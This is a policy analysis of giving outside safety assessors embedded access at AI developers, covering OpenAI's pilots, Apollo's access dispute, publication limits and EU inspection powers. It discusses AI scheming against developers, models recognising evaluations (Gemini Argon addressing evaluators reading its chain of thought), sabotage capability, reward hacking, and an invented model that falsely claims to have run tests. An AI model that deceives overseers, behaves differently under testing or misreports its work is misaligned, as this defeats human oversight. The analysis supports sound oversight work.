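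Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Details of the Hugging Face attack had already drawn public attention to what OpenAI's internal systems could do.

In the following days, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding outside evaluators. The GovAI paper treats Musk's and Nadella's statements as general support, not commitments. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had clearly promised to host assessors.

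The term "employee-like" doesn't specify which employee. Because companies divide secret projects into compartments, a developer could give an outsider the same access as a typical employee and still keep her from the records she most needs. Two proposals published that month addressed this by specifying which employees they meant.

### What access should embedded assessors have?

The GovAI paper compares assessors with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. It organises its recommendations around seven questions.

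| Design question | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models |
| How do they gather information? | Through internal systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do assessments take place? | All year, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
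| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

The paper accepts shorter, repeated visits only as an interim measure. This is sensible because internal systems change quickly. A monitor that passed an inspection in March may not cover an agent the company starts using in May.

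The paper's most important recommendation for the circularity problem covers requests that nobody anticipated. Assessors should get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should tell them the reason. This makes the developer, which can read the file, justify keeping it closed, whereas a show-cause requirement makes the assessor justify opening a file she hasn't read. However, a company could describe almost any training record as a trade secret, so someone other than the project's own managers needs to judge whether a reason is good enough. The rule also doesn't help an assessor who never learns that the file exists, which is why the paper recommends giving her broad access from the start.

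AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets a higher standard. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with several people who work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from the access they ask for. The letter has five conditions:

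1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with it.
2. Companies host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

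The fifth condition is access to the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It also includes "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This limit is fair because those people never agreed to let an outside researcher read their files.

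Neither proposal requires evidence of a fault before the assessor enters the company. An assessor who can see everything a senior researcher sees could still write a vague report if the assessor has no clear question and the company has made no clear promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer.

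Apollo applies this to scheming, which it defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it says a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
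3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim needs different evidence. To check the first, an assessor would need to know what the training system rewarded. To check the second, she needs the model and enough time to design tests that it doesn't recognise as tests. The third requires logs of internal use, and the fourth requires the raw chain of thought and the monitors that read it.

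The method helps with the circularity problem because the developer's claim gives the assessor a reason to ask for the evidence behind it, even if she doesn't suspect that the claim is false. If the company withholds the logs of internal use, she can report that the third claim remains untested. A developer could avoid this scrutiny by making only modest claims, so Apollo's fixed list of four claims matters as much as the method. The claims also limit the search. An assessor who spends four months checking them might overlook a serious security fault unrelated to scheming. The GovAI paper expresses hope that embedded assessments will eventually expose more of these "unknown unknowns".

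### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. The resources it listed included model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

The terms differ considerably between the four.

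| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved | METR researchers | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | A first phase on one training run, with a separate monitoring study planned | A continuing collaboration |
| Systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems in the first stage | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The internals of models, for monitoring and debugging training runs |
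| Staff contact | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | An OpenAI point of contact, and discussions as the assessment requires | Discussions as the assessment requires | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Power to widen scope | Can ask to speak to more people; the wider scope was in dispute in December | Can request more access; OpenAI decides | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run | Works on tasks agreed with OpenAI |

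METR has the most freedom to follow its own leads. It is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks, which can teach it to cheat if cheating scores well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learned more. OpenAI identified the run by its size, so METR did not have to point to a suspected fault before examining it.

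In the first phase, METR's access is limited to the run itself. If METR finds a habit that the model seems to have learned earlier, it may need records from an earlier run, which it won't have, to find out where the habit came from. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't follow up a possible cause in training because of a similar limit.

Transluce's team will review selected evaluations that OpenAI uses after the main stage of training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). The team can read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, along with safety case documents, in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe enough. They may also run some of their own tests on the available models.

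Comparing OpenAI's and Transluce's tests could reveal faults that neither side would find alone. If a model deceives people in 1 per cent of cases in OpenAI's test and 10 per cent in Transluce's, the transcripts may explain the difference. But OpenAI selects the evaluations that Transluce reviews, so good results on those would not show that the rest are sound. Transluce plans to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which will give outsiders some idea of how well the arrangement worked.

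Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the least visible to the public. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027. The pilot would be much easier to defend as preparation for that assessment than as the fulfilment of Altman's pledge.

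Goodfire's arrangement is closer to technical consulting. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings to make their models safer, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire turned down. The work may improve safety a great deal, perhaps more than a critical public report would, but an assessor whose findings go mainly to the developer gives everyone else little independent assurance.

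### Narrow scopes, approved employees and no Slack

Many safety researchers said the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed any real conversation with employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

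The restriction on conversations is the more serious problem. Apollo must involve OpenAI when anyone outside the approved list gets in touch, so an employee cannot warn an assessor in confidence through this channel, and after the dismissals in October many staff would hesitate to use it. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, but this only helps an assessor who already knows whom she wants to meet. The only person who could tell her what to look for may be an engineer she has never heard of who has noticed something wrong.

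Access to Slack would also be useful, because staff often mention an odd result to a colleague weeks before anyone writes a report about it. An assessor who could search those messages might have connected the scattered warnings before the Hugging Face breach. But the messages also contain personal remarks and unrelated business plans. A reasonable compromise would let assessors search the channels used by the teams they are assessing, including old messages, without opening everyone's private conversations.

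OpenAI replied more broadly that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Both points have some merit. Six weeks with an internal-only model and its raw chain of thought is far more access than the three days Apollo had with Astra.

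The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for the particular limits OpenAI chose. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months before the pilots began, and they included direct conversations with staff. Nobody had formally adopted them as an industry standard, but OpenAI could have tried them with one of the four organisations to see whether they caused problems.

Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, distinguished between giving auditors an employee's access and hiring them "to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak was in open conflict with OpenAI by then, but his distinction is the right one for judging the pilots. An assessor hired for a specific job can examine the risk that she and the company have already thought of, but she needs some access that isn't tied to that job to notice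 a different one.

Mowshowitz takes a more favourable view of the pilots, though he agrees that they do not meet the September pledge. He argues that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work and that nobody forced it to. He also notes that the company presented the pilots as honouring its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The pilots could meet one commitment and fall short of the other, so people judging them need to know which one OpenAI is using as the measure.

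### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what Apollo would be allowed to examine. In the November announcement, OpenAI had listed the material for the first stage of Apollo's work: selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. It had also promised access to researchers and computing power. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, now said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

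Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said that discussions were continuing and that he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to test the claims in Apollo's assessment.

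These accounts do not show how much access Apollo will eventually get. Chen's phrase "initial access" suggests that OpenAI may have planned to start small and add more, but Meinke understood the offer to be the full scope. The public list did not specify how many models Apollo would study, and the word "selected" gave OpenAI wide discretion. Still, someone who read in November that Apollo would study several kinds of model, along with internal use, would not have expected an assessment of one part of one model's training.

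EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, presumably because four months of partial access seemed better than another three-day test. The choice was reasonable, but it weakened Apollo's bargaining position once its team had committed.

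The narrowing matters because a developer needs all four of Apollo's claims to be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true and that the claims are independent:

P(all four are true) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Deep access to one subject leaves most of the uncertainty in place. If Apollo studies training in depth and becomes 99 per cent confident in the first claim, its combined confidence in all four claims rises only to 0.99 × 0.9³, or about 72 per cent. If it could become equally confident in all four, the total would be about 96 per cent.

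In practice, the claims are not independent. Finding that training never rewarded subversion would also make it less likely that the model attempted any. The fourth claim affects how far the others can be trusted, since a clean record of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed a subversive model's reasoning. But the calculation also overstates the confidence that the narrow version of the assessment could provide. Evidence about one part of one model's training could not justify 99 per cent confidence even in the first claim, because another part might have rewarded subversion.

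A narrow assessment can still find a serious problem. If Apollo discovers that one stage of training rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors, the first claim is false for that model, whatever the other records contain. But a clean result could mislead, because OpenAI could truthfully describe it as the outcome of a four-month embedded assessment even though the assessment didn't cover most of the company's models and training.

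### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic first worked with an embedded assessor in March, when METR spent three weeks studying only a subset of the company's monitoring systems. After Amodei's pledge, a METR team had what Anthropic calls employee-like access while assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Some questions, such as how fast a company's research is moving, require an assessor inside the company who can learn how the staff work. A test of Claude can measure how quickly the model completes a programming task, but not whether the company's researchers finish their projects sooner, since they may lose the time saved while they wait for computing power or check the model's mistakes. According to NPR, the report that METR published in November raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

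Transluce expects limited access at OpenAI and has said in advance where the limits are, whereas METR saw a great deal at Anthropic that the company then removed from METR's report. METR's judgement is still worth more than Anthropic's own account would be, because METR could check the company's statements against its records.

Anthropic has a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, but without agreed standards, outsiders cannot tell from the label "embedded" which systems Accenture's staff can open. The GovAI paper recommends continuous work, which a large consulting firm can staff more easily than a small nonprofit can. But the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out assessors that do other significant business with the developer, which would exclude Accenture if much of its AI consulting involves Anthropic's products.

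Two assessors inside one company could make up for some of these weaknesses. If Accenture and METR examined the same monitoring system separately and reached different conclusions, Anthropic and its critics would know where to look next. This works only if both can see the relevant records and are free to say that they disagree, as the Forum's second condition requires.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

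The other leading American developers appear to have no comparable arrangement. Hassabis, Musk and Nadella supported the idea in September, but Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had apparently not published terms for hosting embedded assessors by early December. The AI Evaluator Forum cited leaders' statements, but none from Meta's chief executive.

Google and Meta have given outside assessors some access. Both took part in METR's review in early 2026, though METR did not embed staff at either company. Both have also given Apollo models to test before release. Apollo examined Meta's Muse Spark in May and found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen until then.

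Apollo's October assessment of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon ran into the same difficulty. Argon misbehaved much less than earlier Gemini models, but it mentioned being in a test so much more often that Apollo had less confidence in the improvement. When Apollo asked the model whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and reasoned about being honest both there and in its final answer. It also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. Someone working inside Google could have compared these results with Argon's behaviour in ordinary internal use, where it would have had less reason to think an evaluator was reading.

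## What can assessors do when access or publication is refused?

Apollo Research could at least tell readers why its results for Argon deserved less confidence. An assessor cannot force a developer to open a record, but she may similarly be able to publish that she asked for it and was refused. This depends on meta-transparency, an assessor's right to publish the conditions of her work, including what the developer refused. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of its pilot.

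### What a published refusal tells readers

Without meta-transparency, readers can mistake missing evidence for a clean result. "We found no sign that training rewarded deception" might mean that the assessor read all the training records, or that she read half of them and the company withheld the rest.

As an invented example, suppose a model goes through ten stages of training. There is a 20 per cent chance that one stage rewarded deception, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. The assessor asks for the records of every stage, receives seven and finds nothing wrong. If she never misses a fault in the records she reads, the remaining probability is

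P(fault | seven clean stages) = (0.20 × 0.3) ÷ (0.20 × 0.3 + 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 7%

A reader who thinks she saw all ten stages would put the probability of a faulty stage at zero. The 7 per cent figure also assumes that the developer chose which records to withhold regardless of their contents. If the developer knew of any faulty stage and always withheld its record, the seven clean records would provide no evidence and the probability would still be 20 per cent. A reader who knows about the refusal cannot tell which assumption is closer to the truth, but can see that the clean result does not cover three stages.

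The assessor can publish all this without revealing anything in the withheld records. But a refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a company refuses 60 per cent of requests for records that contain a serious problem and 30 per cent of requests for harmless ones. If one record in ten contains a serious problem, a refusal raises the probability that the requested record contains one from 10 to about 18 per cent, so the record is still probably harmless.

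Transluce has promised to report what it requests from OpenAI, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how this affects its conclusions. The effect on its conclusions is the most useful part, because a list of requests alone would not show readers which refusals mattered. Even a complete list would leave out anything an assessor didn't know to request. She may also not request a record that she expects the company to withhold, which would make the company look more open than it is.

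The sample clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by those clauses would have needed permission to tell readers how the contract limited what she could disclose. The November pilots are a clear improvement on this.

### What the pilots let assessors publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

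Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The limit on redactions is valuable but hard to enforce, because an embarrassing passage about training will often also contain confidential information.

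The agreement with Transluce also bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is much broader than redaction, because it covers even results that would seldom help a competitor build a model, such as the percentage of the time an unreleased model lies. The 2025 clauses counted a model as non-public only until its release, so an assessor could wait and then seek approval to publish. Transluce did not explain in its announcement what happens if OpenAI releases one of the internal-only models before the report comes out.

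Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI gives a formal attestation (an official company statement) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for attestation, because an engineer talking over lunch may be guessing or may know only part of a project, and readers could mistake a published remark for the company's position. But an assessor could address this by describing the remark as one employee's unconfirmed account. The attestation rule goes further and lets the company decide whether the assessor can publish the account.

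### An invented finding and its published version

A hypothetical assessor at OpenAI works under both Transluce's rule on internal-only models and Apollo's rule on employees. She wants to know whether models lie about having checked their own work.

1. She reads 2,000 transcripts from an internal-only model. In 180 of them, or 9 per cent, the model claims to have run a test that it never ran.
2. She gives the same tasks to a released model and finds the false claim in 60 of 2,000 transcripts, or 3 per cent.
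3. An engineer tells her that the training system gave higher scores to answers that mentioned tests, without checking that the model had run them. He thinks the newer model had more of this training.
4. She asks for the reward records to check his explanation. OpenAI declines because they would reveal how it trains its models.
5. She asks OpenAI to attest to the explanation. It declines because its own staff have not finished looking into the matter.
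6. She submits her draft, and OpenAI redacts the kind of task on which the released model lied most often, because this would reveal the contents of an internal test.

| What she knows | What limits publication | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| The internal-only model lies in 9% of transcripts | Ban on results about internal-only models | Nothing about the result |
| The released model lies in 3% of transcripts | No ban, but OpenAI reviews the draft | The figure and how she measured it |
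| The engineer's explanation | No attestation and no independent confirmation | That OpenAI declined to attest to an employee's statement |
| Which records would test the explanation | OpenAI's refusal to provide them | That she requested training records and OpenAI declined |
| The kind of task with the most lies | Redaction | That OpenAI removed details about where the behaviour was most common |

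The published summary might read: "A released OpenAI model falsely claimed to have tested its work in 3 per cent of transcripts. We could not establish why. OpenAI declined to provide training records that might explain it or to attest to an employee's account of the cause."

Every sentence in that summary is true, and readers can see that the cause is unknown. But it omits the most urgent part of the finding, that the newer model lies three times as often. Meta-transparency helps less here than with a refused record. The assessor can disclose the ban, but her disclosure would be the same whether the internal-only model lied in 9 per cent of transcripts or in none.

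The circularity problem also arises at publication. The engineer's remark gives the assessor good reason to request the reward records. When OpenAI withholds them, she loses her best chance of confirming the remark independently, so she cannot publish it without OpenAI's attestation.

Requesting an attestation may also expose the employee. If the assessor has spoken to only three people on a team, the company can probably guess which of them told her about the training. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, that risk alone could keep engineers quiet.

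### How independent is an appeal?

When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact there. The contact can clear up misunderstandings but is not independent, and may have made or relayed the disputed decision.

Transluce can then go to OpenAI's executives, who can overrule a cautious lawyer or a team leader protecting a project. But executives also answer for the company's launch dates and reputation, so they have more reason than most employees to keep a damaging result quiet.

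As a last step, Transluce can take a complaint directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so executives cannot stop a complaint from reaching the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent. It is more independent than the company's managers because it does not run the projects under assessment, but unlike a court or a regulator, it belongs to the organisation that controls the company.

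The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it can compare the two versions and judge whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or an unwelcome result. In the invented case, its members would learn the 9 per cent figure and could ask what OpenAI planned to do about it. A dispute over access is harder for the committee to judge, because the withheld record will not be in the report. Unless its members read the record themselves, they have to choose between OpenAI's description of it and the guess of an assessor who has not seen it.

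Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for any of these steps and includes no requirement that the committee explain its decisions publicly. If each step took a week, half of the six-week pilot would be over before Transluce had an answer. A fairer procedure would have both sides choose someone outside OpenAI in advance to read the disputed record within a few days.

Outside OpenAI, assessors can appeal only to the public. Apollo did so in December, when it said that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment. It could say this while the pilot was still under way because it had the right to discuss its working conditions. OpenAI was probably correct that Apollo hoped to influence the negotiations, but that is a legitimate use of the right. If a report comes out months later, readers can discount its conclusions, but it is too late to get the assessor better access.

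### The dispute that Reuters reported

OpenAI and the assessors agreed these terms after a private argument about who would control the reports. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

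According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to competitors. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) summarised Reuters' report that both companies had wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

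Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

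These replies are more informative than the anonymous claims. Anthropic's reply confirms that some evaluators could not publish without its approval, despite Amodei's statement a month earlier. Its reason has some merit, since a new firm is more likely to misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But Anthropic could correct factual errors by commenting on a draft, without a veto. New firms also have the least bargaining power and the greatest need for a published record, so a veto could keep them from building the reputation they need to publish without approval. OpenAI's reply fits the terms it announced a month later.

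The proposed security measures would make assessments less useful. An employee who wants to report a problem will be less candid if a colleague from the security team is in the room. Banning individuals from working at two companies at once is easier to justify, as long as their organisation can send a different team to each. Extending the ban to whole organisations would prevent reviews like the one METR carried out at four companies in early 2026.

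Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a competitor could copy how OpenAI rewards a model during training, but an assessor could use the same information to find out why the model lied. Clearer definitions of a trade secret will not resolve such cases. Someone has to decide how much of the evidence the public needs, and the developer has a large say in that decision under the arrangements at both companies.

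### Will the developer invite a critic back?

Assessors may soften a report to stay on good terms with a company, even when nobody redacts it. METR and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach both acknowledged this pressure. Transluce will face it this winter. Transluce and OpenAI have not finalised the details of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027, so Transluce may be writing about the limits of its pilot while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for that assessment.

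The pressure can distort the public record even if every assessor resists it. Suppose ten groups assess AI companies, and five always publish complaints about access while the other five keep quiet. Each year the companies invite back 90 per cent of the quiet groups and 60 per cent of the outspoken ones. After three years, about 3.6 quiet groups and 1.1 outspoken ones would remain on average. The outspoken share would fall from half to less than a quarter, even though no group changed what it was willing to publish.

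Assessors can make complaints less risky by making them routine. If every report includes the same table of requests and answers, recording a refusal is an ordinary part of the job rather than a decision to embarrass the developer. Transluce's advance promise to report refusals works this way. OpenAI knew about the promise before the pilot began, and leaving the refusals out would break a public commitment. But a developer that dislikes the table can still choose another assessor next time.

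Two proposals would reduce developers' control over assessors' income. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier AI companies to pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first contributions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, because outside assessments still rely on vendors that the companies select. Pooled funding would make an assessor's budget depend less on whether any one company is satisfied with its work. It would do little for Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI but still needs its permission for access.

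### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Assessors have also tried to set standards for their own independence. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessment organisations, published *AEF-1*, a standard with a checklist assessors can complete for each evaluation. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor, and the assessor must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot. According to its *Governance*, Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum.

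Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questioned how independent the Forum's twelve members are. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers how they would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. He expected defenders to answer that some donors had moved their investments into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold their shares, but he objected to the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

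His evidence shows that these connections exist, but not that they changed a finding. METR has published conclusions that were unwelcome to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The bias could also run the other way, since charities worried about catastrophic risk might prefer to fund evaluators who find it. Either way, readers have good reason to want the connections disclosed. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a sensible test for this: whether full knowledge of a conflict would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment.

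People involved with the Forum responded to the article by privately pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then criticised that standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He describes no other response, and this one does not answer his later, more specific criticisms.

The strongest of these is about employment. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone with a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team assessing Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, even though the checklist answer was "No". He cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR was more open than the question required. He also points out that a contributor to METR's Frontier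 Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in the review, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The AEF-1 question could cover the same period and include consulting work and job negotiations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer, but not the developer's competitors, from controlling the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if Goodfire wrote a critical report on OpenAI, readers would want to know that a rival owned part of Goodfire.

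Very strict rules against company ties would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier companies train their models, because they learned it by working at one. Two American heart associations use a helpful compromise when writing medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An assessor could similarly let someone who recently worked at OpenAI help find the right records while other people interpret them.

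Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access influences assessors. This is true of any standard that only assessors adopt. They can disclose that they hope to be invited back, but only the developer can promise not to hold a critical report against them.

### Testing without an invitation

An assessor who cannot get access or acceptable terms can still test a public product without asking the developer. In 2024 this carried legal and practical risks. Developers' terms of service often prohibited attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which a safety test may involve. That March, Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers called for a "safe harbor" for good-faith testing in the paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

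Researchers have asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules such as reporting dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbor would protect them from losing their accounts for the same work. Researchers need both, because someone protected from lawsuits can still lose months of work when an automated system closes her account.

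The idea of legal protection for assessors came from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to look for flaws. Experts at a later workshop run by Stanford, MIT and Princeton again called for legal protection and for standard evaluation practices, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Companies have been more willing to adopt the parts that resemble ordinary security research. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and rewards them through a bug bounty programme. OpenAI and Anthropic also let vetted users do cybersecurity work that safeguards would otherwise block. But a bounty for security flaws does not necessarily protect someone who shows that a chatbot encourages delusions, and a company can still refuse to approve a researcher for its vetted scheme.

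A full safe harbor would help most with harms that appear in public products. Researchers could publish their findings without submitting a draft or worrying about whether they would be invited again. The safe harbor would not help the assessor in the invented case publish her most important result, because nobody outside OpenAI can test a model the company has never released.

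## When can governments require access without evidence of harm?

Nobody outside OpenAI can test its unreleased models without its agreement, but a government can pass a law that makes agreement unnecessary. If that law lets officials look only after they show that something is wrong, the circularity problem returns, because they may need access to find that evidence. The most important part of such a law is therefore its trigger, the condition that must be met before outsiders may see a developer's models or records.

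The main laws on frontier AI are the EU's AI Act and three American state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws, and the EU code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, use five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | SB 315 | A year passes | An independent auditor checks the company |
| Release of a model | EU code of practice | The company plans to release a model with systemic risk | Outside evaluators test it, with exceptions |
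| Official's request | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Officials need the information or access for their task | Documents, or access up to the model's weights |
| Reasoned suspicion | AI Act, Article 90 | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | Experts may send officials an alert |
| Incident | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | A "critical safety incident" | The company sends officials a report |

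Only the last two require a sign that something may be wrong.

### Does the EU need an alert before it can inspect a model?

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

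Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must specify what information it wants, which could be difficult if it doesn't know what records exist. But it can ask for a category of records, such as those on every case in which a model escaped its test environment, without naming specific files.

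Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate their systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Article 90 allows them to issue an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They must describe the relevant facts and give their reasons, and at least a simple majority of members (31 of 60) must agree, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

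The AI Office can evaluate a model without waiting for an alert from the panel, because the words "in particular" make an alert only one of the possible reasons for an evaluation. If it had to wait, the panel's 31 members would have to describe a specific danger in a model they have no right of their own to inspect. The panel can, however, ask the Commission to request information on its behalf if it explains why its work requires this, so it can collect evidence before it votes.

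The AI Office still has to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission has to state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it, but it can do this without knowing what it will find. The compliance ground is a little harder to use than the systemic-risk ground because it alone requires that the developer's information was insufficient, and a developer that has sent thousands of pages can argue that it was sufficient.

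### How much can the Commission demand to see?

The Commission set out the details in July 2026, in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. It may ask for source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include "all levels of access granted to employees" and go further, so a company cannot refuse merely because its own staff lack the same access. None of the four organisations in OpenAI's November pilots has terms this strong.

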